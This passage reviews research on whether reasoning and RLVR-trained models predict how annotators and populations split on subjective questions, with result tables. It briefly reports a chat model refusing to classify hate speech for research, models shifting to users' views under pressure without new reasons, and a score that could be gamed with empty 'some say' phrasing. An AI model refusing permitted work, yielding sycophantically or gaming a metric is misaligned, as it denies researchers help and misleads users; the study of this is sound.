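The team either asked models what percentage of annotators would give the positive label, or asked ten times for the most likely label and counted the replies. The stated percentage was closer to the human split in 98% of comparisons on divided items, and had the higher variance correlation in 95% of comparisons on random items.

Sampling was at a disadvantage because the question asked for the most likely label. A model that knows that 60% of people would call a post hateful should answer "hateful" all ten times. The spread of its replies reflects its doubt about what the majority thinks rather than the size of the minority. Ni and colleagues therefore base their main conclusions about disagreement on stated percentages, and the results below also use them. Sampling predicted the majority label better, and with it the R1 models beat the chat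 models at that task in 62.5% of comparisons.

### What the 18% counts

The headline result is that RLVR models won only 18% of comparisons on divided items. There were 50 comparisons, one for each combination of model size, dataset and prompt with or without examples. The published results for individual models reproduce the 18% only if an R1 model must beat both of its chat counterpart's scores, with and without chain of thought, for the comparison to count as a win. This happened in 9 comparisons. The R1 model beat the chat model's score with chain of thought in 11 comparisons, and its score without chain of thought in 25.

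Three equally good methods would each come first about a third of the time, so the benchmark for this count is 33%, not 50%. The R1 models came first much less often than that on divided items. On random items, they came first in 40% of comparisons on variance correlation, a difference that was not statistically significant, and in 62% on average distance.

The table averages the scores over all five datasets and all five sizes.

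| Test | Chat models, direct answer | Chat models, chain of thought | R1 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided items, distance, no examples | 0.260 | 0.211 | 0.246 |
| Divided items, distance, five examples | 0.243 | 0.238 | 0.264 |
| Random items, distance, no examples | 0.254 | 0.235 | 0.228 |
| Random items, distance, five examples | 0.263 | 0.243 | 0.233 |
| Random items, variance correlation, no examples | 0.224 | 0.235 | 0.240 |
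| Random items, variance correlation, five examples | 0.189 | 0.228 | 0.244 |

Chain of thought helped the chat models in every row. On divided items, it beat direct answers in 70% of comparisons. Without examples in the prompt, the R1 models did worse on divided items than chat models using chain of thought on all five datasets, but better than chat models answering directly on four. With examples, they did worse than chat models answering directly on four of the five. On random items, the R1 models had the best average in every row, though by small margins.

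Ni and colleagues also made the R1 models reason for longer by replacing the marker that ends their reasoning with the word "Wait". This rarely made a significant difference. On divided items, extending the reasoning once improved the prediction in 60% of cases and extending it twice did so in 57.5%, but neither result was statistically significant.

### Most of the "RLVR" models had no RLVR

The next table breaks down the nine wins on divided items by model size.

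| Size | Model labelled RLHF | Model labelled RLVR | Wins for the "RLVR" model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Tülu 3.1 8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0 of 10 |
| 14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 3 of 10 |
| 32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1 of 10 |
| 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0 of 10 |
| 671B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 5 of 10 |

The four smaller models on the RLVR side were distilled, so they had not been trained with RLVR themselves. They won only 4 of their 40 comparisons. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with RLVR, won 5 of 10.

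Ni and colleagues labelled their 8-billion-parameter RLHF and RLVR models the wrong way round. They used Tülu 3.1 as the RLHF model because Meta's own chat model refused to classify hate speech. But according to Ai2's *Welcome to Open Instruct*, the last stage of Tülu 3.1's training was RLVR with GRPO. The model labelled RLVR, which Tülu 3.1 beat, had not been through RLVR.

The 70-billion-parameter pair is a cleaner test because the distilled model started from the same Llama chat model it was compared with, although it tests the effect of imitating R1. On divided items without examples, the chat model's average distance was 0.273 when it answered directly and 0.186 with chain of thought. The distilled model's was 0.244. The imitated long reasoning was therefore better than no reasoning but clearly worse than the short chain of thought that the original model wrote when prompted.

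At the largest size, R1 and DeepSeek-V3 with chain of thought were almost level without examples (0.217 and 0.214), and R1 was better with examples (0.238 and 0.263). Ni and colleagues found no significant sign that the effect of reasoning depends on model size, but with only ten comparisons at each size, the test could easily have missed one. R1 and V3 also differ in ways other than RLVR. The study is good evidence that models distilled from R1 do worse than chat models using chain of thought on items where people disagree, but weak evidence that RLVR is the cause.

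### Divided items reward middling predictions

The choice of test items also affects the result. On every divided item, the positive share lies between a third and two thirds, so a program that ignored the text and always answered 50% would have an average distance of at most 0.167. That is lower than every average for divided items in the first table above.

Ni and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small classifier, on the human labels. Its distance on HelpSteer2's divided items was 0.094, the lowest for any model on any dataset in the study. But its variance correlation on random HelpSteer2 items was 0.003, so it could not identify which items people would dispute. It had probably learned to predict close to 50% for every item.

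On randomly chosen items, however, a model can score better by ignoring disagreement. Suppose that it cannot tell apart 100 posts, of which 60 are unanimously judged harmless and 40 split people evenly. Predicting that 20% of people will judge each post harmful, which is the true average, gives an average distance of 0.24 from the actual shares, while predicting 0% gives 0.20.

Both main results could therefore arise because the chat models predict more disagreement everywhere, which would help them on divided items and hurt them on items where people mostly agree. Ni and colleagues suggest much the same in their appendix. Variance correlation on random items is a better test of how well a model identifies the items people disagree on, and on that measure the R1 models scored slightly higher on average than the chat models.

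### How the models reasoned about annotators

To find out why the predictions differed, the researchers read the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on 40 items, 20 with high disagreement and 20 with low. They report that in 85% of cases, R1's reasoning focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way. V3's reasoning dealt more with how people from different backgrounds might react, although both models had the same instructions.

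For example, several posts attacked "the left". R1 did not classify the left as a protected group under the guidelines, so it predicted little disagreement. V3's reasoning was that people who identify with the left might find such a post offensive. V3's prediction had the higher variance in 87.5% of the cases.

Ni and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics and code, which have one right answer, teaches models to focus on the objective parts of a prompt. That is plausible, but 40 items is a small sample, and they chose the items on which the two models differed most. The 85% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often R1 reasons this way on ordinary posts. It also comes from the one pair in which the RLVR model did about as well as its counterpart.

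Considering more perspectives did not always make V3 more accurate. It tended to give higher hate scores to posts with capital letters and exclamation marks. It predicted that 60% of annotators would call "DEFEND EUROPA" hateful and R1 predicted 30%, but none did. R1, by contrast, often gave high scores to conservative political posts that annotators agreed were not hate speech.

### What human labels add

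Small classifiers trained on human votes often beat all the large models. Ni and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT and another small model, DeBERTa-V3, on between 1,250 and 2,000 items per dataset, using the squared difference between the predicted and actual shares as the loss. On random posts from Gab, DeBERTa-V3 had a variance correlation of 0.55 and an average distance of 0.115. The best scores from any large model were 0.46 and 0.135. The classifiers also did best on the random items of all three GoEmotions datasets.

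The two classifiers failed on HelpSteer2's random items, where neither had a variance correlation above 0.02, compared with 0.23 for the best large model. This approach also needs several human labels for each of a thousand or more items, which most projects do not have.

Labelled examples in the prompt were not a reliable substitute. They improved predictions for random Gab posts in 80% of comparisons but increased the average distance on HelpSteer2 in all of them. Examples may work better for predicting individual annotators' labels. For a competition on learning from disagreement, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) used examples to predict how each annotator would label an item. Adding up those predictions gave a competitive estimate of the overall split of labels.

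Ni and colleagues found that larger models were better at predicting the majority label in 87% of the settings tested, but were better in only 57% of settings on items that people disagreed about.

### Does long reasoning help?

Other studies compare reasoning models before and after they reason, with more favourable results. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven reasoning models on three parts of ChaosNLI. They calculated each model's distribution over the options from its scores for the first answer token, then measured its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human votes, where zero means the distributions are identical. Reasoning brought the model closer to the human split in 19 of 21 cases, sometimes while accuracy on the majority label fell.

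The team then gave each model the reasoning written by the others. The choice of reasoning explained about 99% of the variation in accuracy, but the model receiving it explained 68% to 83% of the variation in divergence. Chen and colleagues conclude that long reasoning determines the top answer but has little effect on how the model divides the remaining probability.

This does not contradict the results on divided items, because Chen and colleagues tested no chat models. Their seven models included the 70-billion-parameter distilled model from Ni and colleagues' study, which improved with reasoning on all three parts. Answering before reasoning is also an unfamiliar task for a reasoning model, which may make the "before" scores worse.

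In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested whether techniques that help reasoning models in mathematics also help them predict disagreement. They had Qwen3-32B predict the distribution of annotators' ratings ten times for each item. They then either averaged the ten predictions or had a model grade the steps of the reasoning and kept the prediction with the highest grade. In the results below, the grader was Qwen3-32B itself. For sarcasm and paraphrases, which people rated on a scale, they measured error with the Wasserstein distance. This is based on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn the predicted distribution into the actual one, so predicting a 5 instead of a 6 is a smaller error than predicting a 1. For irony and for whether one sentence follows from another, they summed the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares.

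| Method | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Irony | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 1.00 | 1.96 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Average of ten | 0.91 | 1.78 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Best-graded reasoning | 1.01 | 1.93 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Closest of the ten to the human split | 0.51 | 1.29 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Averaging helped on every dataset, while choosing by the quality of the reasoning barely helped. The last row shows that good predictions were often among the ten, but the grader failed to select them. In mathematics, a mistake in the reasoning suggests that the answer is wrong, but a sound argument about a sarcastic remark can still lead to a poor estimate of how many people would find it sarcastic.

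Ni and colleagues sampled the R1 models' percentages at a temperature of 0.6 and the chat models' at 0, so random variation, which averaging reduces, may have added to the R1 models' errors in the earlier comparison.

No study from 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison with models that differ only in RLVR, and *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence on reasoning and disagreement as mixed. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), long reasoning improved prediction of GoEmotions labels in 12 of 14 comparisons. Predicting how people split between labels is harder. *CAREBench* (2026), which covers people's judgments of emotional situations, found that models reproduced the pattern of disagreement little better than chance, and that giving them relevant reasoning helped only modestly.

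### Other signs of disagreement

A model's behaviour can show which items people disagree on, even when its stated percentages are poor. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) asked people and reasoning models how likely one event was, given another. Gemini 3 wrote longer chains of thought on items where people's answers were more spread out (correlation 0.50). The combined predictions of all the models matched the distribution of human answers better than one model's did, but not as well as one group of people matched another.

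Disagreement between models can also indicate where people disagree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models disagreed with one another much more on the texts that divided human coders. In the studies where the coders were more reliable, the models' average agreement with another human coder fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. A developer who runs several models can use their disagreement to decide which texts need human review, without prompting any of them for a percentage.

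### Rewarding the split itself

The usual RLVR reward depends on a single correct answer, but nothing in GRPO requires that. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) uses GRPO with a reward that is higher the closer the model's predicted distribution is to the annotators' votes:

reward for matching = 1 − Jensen-Shannon distance between the predicted and actual distributions

If annotators split 60% to 40%, a prediction of 60% earns the full reward of 1 and a prediction of 100% earns less. The method also adjusts the reward according to how much the annotators disagreed. A program can easily calculate this reward, so disagreement can itself be a verifiable target. But the data is expensive, because each training item needs labels from several people.

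## Reflecting the spread of opinion in a population

A model that predicts how annotators will split is making a forecast. A chatbot that someone asks about taxes or religion has a different problem, because people disagree, no answer is correct, and it still has to reply. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model can represent many people's views:

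- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population agrees with it.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers faithfully from a particular perspective, such as a culture or a political group, when someone asks it to.
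- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail the others. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) gives an example from a US survey that asked how much priority the federal government should give to increasing spending on education. About 54% of people said it should be a top priority, 34% called it important but not a top priority, 8% a lower priority, and 4% said it should not be done. Here is how three imaginary models would do on this question.

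| What the model does | Overton | Steerable | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always explains the case for all four answers | Yes | No | No |
| Always picks one answer at random, in the survey's proportions | No | No | Yes |
| Says "a top priority", but gives a group's commonest answer on request | No | Yes, for the group's majority | No |

Each kind of pluralism also requires a judgment that its definition leaves open. For Overton pluralism, someone must decide which answers are reasonable. A threshold of 5% support would exclude the last answer on education, while too low a threshold creates false balance. Steering can reduce a group to a stereotype. Distributional pluralism needs a target population, and a model that matches that population repeats harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. Sorensen and colleagues don't think every model should have all three kinds. A customer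 service bot, for example, should not vary its answers at random.

### The first comparisons with surveys

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans. They treated the probabilities that a model gave to the option letters as its distribution of opinion, and compared it with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. For a question with N options,

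match = 1 − (Wasserstein distance between the two distributions) / (N − 1)

The distance between neighbouring options is one step, and a perfect match scores 1. A model can score high even if it always gives the same answer. On the education question, a model that always answered "a top priority" would score 0.79, while one that gave all four options equal probability would score 0.71.

The next table compares OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

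| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The later model matched all of these groups less well, with the largest drops for conservatives and people on low incomes. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, often the most common view among liberals and moderates. For example, it expressed over 99% approval of Joe Biden, which exaggerates even Democrats' approval of him. A reward from pooled preferences can produce this kind of collapse. But feedback training did not always have this effect. AI21's feedback-tuned model matched moderates almost as well as its base model did (0.804 compared with 0.810).

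All the models represented people over 65 poorly. Almost none of the labelers for InstructGPT were that old, though Santurkar and colleagues caution that they don't know who rated answers for OpenAI's commercial models. When the researchers described a group in the prompt or told the model to pretend to belong to it, most models matched the group somewhat better, but the gaps between well-represented and poorly represented groups remained.

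Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues extended the comparison to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), using GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from two international surveys. They tested one Anthropic model, trained with RLHF and with AI feedback based on written principles. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. When the questions were in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, its answers were still not closest to those of people who speak these languages.

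Durmus and colleagues did not test a base model, so they could not measure the overall effect of preference training. When they varied the amount of RLHF, they were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model matched. The model's leaning towards Western opinion may therefore have come mainly from elsewhere, such as its mostly English pretraining data.

Prompting a model to answer as someone from a particular country can shift its answers towards a stereotype instead of the country's actual spread of opinion. When asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model chose "morally unacceptable" 0.8% of the time. When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would answer, this rose to 73.9%, although only about 31% of Russians gave that answer. The model chose "morally acceptable" 0.5% of the time, compared with 42.1% of Russians.

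Sorensen and colleagues compared several models before and after alignment training. The table shows each model's Jensen-Shannon distance from Americans' answers on GlobalOpinionQA and from people's answers to a personality questionnaire.

| Model | US opinion, before | US opinion, after | Personality, before | Personality, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
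| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The match got worse in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is hard to interpret because OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 models, and Sorensen and colleagues could not confirm how the two replacements were related. Even the base models were a poor match. The distance between Japanese and American opinion was 0.26, and every model was further than that from American opinion.

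RLHF cannot be the whole explanation either. Alpaca and Tulu, which were made from the original LLaMA by supervised fine-tuning alone, were also further from US opinion (0.41 and 0.52) than their base model (0.38). Olmo 3 also lost most of its variety on value-laden prompts during supervised fine-tuning.

### What later tests confirmed and corrected

The early studies mostly read opinions from token probabilities, which suits base models better than chat models. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, asked instruction-tuned models to state what percentage of people would choose each option, and found that this worked much better for them. They still used token probabilities for base models. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets, covering opinions, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other kinds of judgment, and scores a model by

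100 × [1 − (model's distance from people) / (distance of equal probabilities from people)]

A perfect prediction scores 100, and giving every option equal probability scores 0. The best base model scored only 16. The advantage of base models in the early studies may therefore have come partly from spreading their probabilities widely, without much knowledge of what people think.

Larger instruction-tuned models did better than their base versions. Qwen2.5-72B scored 13 as a base model and 28 after instruction tuning. Small models often did worse after tuning, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 Instruct scored −21. Overall, instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where most people agreed and worsened them where opinion was divided. Hu and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects of tuning, which makes models better at following the instruction to predict a population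 but also makes their distributions too narrow.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, at 41, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 35. More reasoning at the time of answering did not improve scores. Current models probably do better than these older ones, because scores rose with model size and were closely correlated with performance on a test of knowledge and reasoning.

*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) also found that, on tasks of this kind, instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models were worse calibrated than their base models in all ten comparisons. The paper's own post-training method, which aims to cover whole distributions, gave the best calibration in 9 of 15 comparisons with base and instruction-tuned models. Post-training therefore does not have to narrow the range of a model's answers if its objective rewards a spread of answers.

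Preference training may be less harmful to Overton pluralism. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the argument that the two are compatible because long conversational answers usually include several perspectives. Sorensen and colleagues were more cautious because people also tend to prefer assertive answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a single small model with the explicit goal of presenting several perspectives.

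### Rewarding a group's commonest answer

A survey records people's answers, so a program can check a prediction against them. In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) used this to apply RLVR to opinions. Their model receives a survey question and the name of a group, such as liberals, and reasons before picking an answer. The reward is 1 if it picks the group's most common answer and 0 otherwise.

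They compared this with supervised fine-tuning on the same answers without reasoning, and with fine-tuning on reasoning written by GPT-4.1 Mini. They also used Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset in which the model decides whether a given moral value supports an action, opposes it or does neither. The table gives accuracy.

| Training | OpinionQA, Llama 3 8B | OpinionQA, Qwen2.5 7B | Value Kaleidoscope, Llama 3 8B | Value Kaleidoscope, Qwen2.5 7B |
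|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with chain of thought | 53.5% | 55.7% | 62.4% | 65.5% |
| SFT on answers | 67.7% | 69.4% | 77.1% | 78.8% |
| SFT on written reasoning | 65.8% | 66.1% | 76.9% | 76.1% |
| RLVR | 72.3% | 70.2% | 81.1% | 81.3% |

RLVR was the most accurate method in all four cases, though its lead over ordinary fine-tuning on OpinionQA was less than a point for Qwen. With RLVR, Llama matched the accuracy of the other fine-tuning methods on OpinionQA using 25% to 30% of the training examples. RLVR depends on labelled answers to similar questions.

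RLVR also seemed to make the model consider more points of view. Another model could infer Llama's final answer from its reasoning in 79% of OpinionQA cases before training but only 70% afterwards. Zhang and colleagues read 20 cases from Value Kaleidoscope in which the inferred and final answers differed, and in all 20 the model had weighed opposing perspectives. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about annotators had shown the opposite tendency, so training on mathematics, unlike RLVR on opinions, may make a model consider fewer points of view.

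This reward teaches steerability towards a majority. If the named group is the whole US public, "a top priority" gets a reward of 1 on the education question and every other answer gets 0. The rewards would be the same if 95% of people had chosen "a top priority" instead of 54%. The reward therefore gives the model no incentive to learn how large the majority is or what everyone else thinks.

### One model for each person

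Another way to represent a population is to model its members individually. Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss election candidates, 6 German parties and 21 US voters. They used GRPO, rewarding a model when its answer matched the person's or party's actual answer, with smaller rewards for the format and length of its reasoning. Each Swiss model was trained on 48 policy questions and tested on 12 new ones.

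The team measured success with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to each possible answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on the Swiss questions, supervised fine-tuning scored 63, GRPO alone 55, and fine-tuning followed by GRPO 67, compared with 50 for random guessing. The combination beat fine-tuning alone in eight of nine model-dataset pairs. The US voters were hardest to predict, with a best score of 45 compared with 33 for guessing, partly because the models did poorly on neutral answers.

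If each model were accurate, a representative collection of them would reproduce the public's disagreements, even though each had learned only one right answer per question. Berdoz and colleagues say that training enough models would currently cost too much. Their models also made errors that would distort the combined result. On average, models of right-wing Swiss candidates gave answers to the left of the candidates' own, and models of left-wing and centrist candidates gave answers to the right of theirs. An electorate simulated with these models would look less polarised than the real one.

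Predictions were also generally worse for right-wing people. To test whether the base model's political bias was responsible, the team reversed every Swiss candidate's answers and retrained the models. The models of right-wing candidates improved but still scored below the original models of left-wing candidates, so bias in the base model may not be the only cause.

### Rewarding the whole distribution

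A reward can also pay for matching the survey's percentages. SHALA-LLM does this for annotators by scoring the percentages that the model states. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, instead trained a model to give ordinary answers whose frequencies match a survey. For each answer in a group of samples,

reward = 2 × (its share in the survey) − (share of the other samples that give the same answer)

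The first term favours popular answers, and the second discourages repetition. On average, the group's reward is highest when the model gives each answer exactly as often as the survey's respondents did.

Standard GRPO nevertheless fails with this reward, because it compares each sample with the rest of its group. Suppose the model gives two answers to the education question. If both are "a top priority", each loses a point for repetition, but their rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing. If one is "a top priority" and the other is "important", neither is penalised, and the more popular answer gets a reward of 1.08 while the other gets 0.68. The penalty therefore has no effect, and training always favours the more popular answer.

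Larger groups reduce the problem but do not remove it. Gao and colleagues derive a formula for where training settles, which gives these results for the education question.

| Method | Top priority | Important | Lower priority | Should not be done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 2 samples | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, 4 samples | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, 8 samples | 73% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, very large groups | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
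| Team-GRPO | 54% | 34% | 8% | 4% |

The proposed method, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with the change it makes to the whole group's average reward. This penalises a repeated answer for lowering the other sample's reward as well as its own. With groups of four, tripling the repetition penalty in ordinary GRPO has the same effect on average, but with groups of two, no increase in the penalty does.

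A test of the prediction on GlobalOpinionQA used a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and two samples per question. GRPO raised the squared error between the model's answers and people's from 0.20 to 0.49, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08. Both methods used the same reward, so this is strong evidence that the update rule caused the collapse.

Together, these experiments suggest that the choice of reward limits RLVR's ability to represent opinion more than the use of a programmed check does. RLVR can teach a model the distribution of opinion if it rewards matching that distribution, but not if it rewards giving the most common answer. Even the right reward is not enough if the algorithm compares answers with each other in a way that always favours the most common one.

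### How far training on surveys generalises

Surveys cover few of the questions that people ask, so distributional training is much more useful if its effects extend to questions outside the surveys. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues were unsure whether they would. Jo tested this by training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with cross-entropy instead of reinforcement learning. The target probability for each option was its share of the survey answers.

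On questions the model had not seen, its average Wasserstein distance from public opinion fell from 0.22 to 0.13 after training. Applying one temperature to all the original model's answers reduced the distance to 0.17, so just making the model less confident achieved roughly half of the improvement. Training on one topic improved the match on almost every other topic, with the largest gains between related topics such as politics and trust in institutions.

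Training on OpinionQA made the model worse on almost all of the MMLU exam subjects that Jo shows. A second version, trained on the distribution of short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, improved on MMLU but cut off about a third of its stories early and often told jokes without a punchline. Because the model was so small, these results show that side effects are possible but are a poor estimate of what would happen to a current model.

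Prompting can generalise better than fine-tuning. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a model generate several perspectives within each of a country's demographic groups, predict answers from each, and average the predictions. The method uses population statistics but no survey answers. On unseen questions from GlobalOpinionQA, it was closer to public opinion than fine-tuning on survey distributions for three of four models. Fine-tuning was clearly closer for the fourth, Mistral-7B, with a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.217 compared with 0.292. For Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning gave a distance of 0.539, worse than the 0.394 from asking the model directly without fine-tuning.

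Weighting demographic groups equally worked slightly better than weighting them by size, so some of the benefit may come from averaging many viewpoints, even if the weights do not match the population's make-up.

### Matching the public while agreeing with everyone

A model can match public opinion overall without ever showing anyone a view they disagree with. If it tells each user in a representative sample what that user already thinks about education spending, its answers will split 54%, 34%, 8% and 4%, matching the survey exactly. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that pluralism also depends on what happens within a conversation, including whether the model mentions other reasonable views and whether it changes its position because of an argument or because of pressure.

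The test used prompts in which a user states a contested view and then insists on it without offering new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73% of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81% of 100. Only 18% of Claude's changes of position and 11% of GPT-4o's rested on a new reason. The test was small, covered two models that are no longer current, and deliberately applied pressure, so it does not show how often models yield to users in ordinary use. It also did not compare models before and after training, so it cannot show that RLHF was the cause.

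Survey matching is still useful despite this objection, because a researcher estimating public opinion needs the right distribution whether or not the model would challenge anyone in conversation. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that aggregate measures remain necessary and offer their conversational score as an addition. They advise against training directly on this score, because a model could score well by adding "some say X, others say Y" to its answers even when there is no real disagreement.
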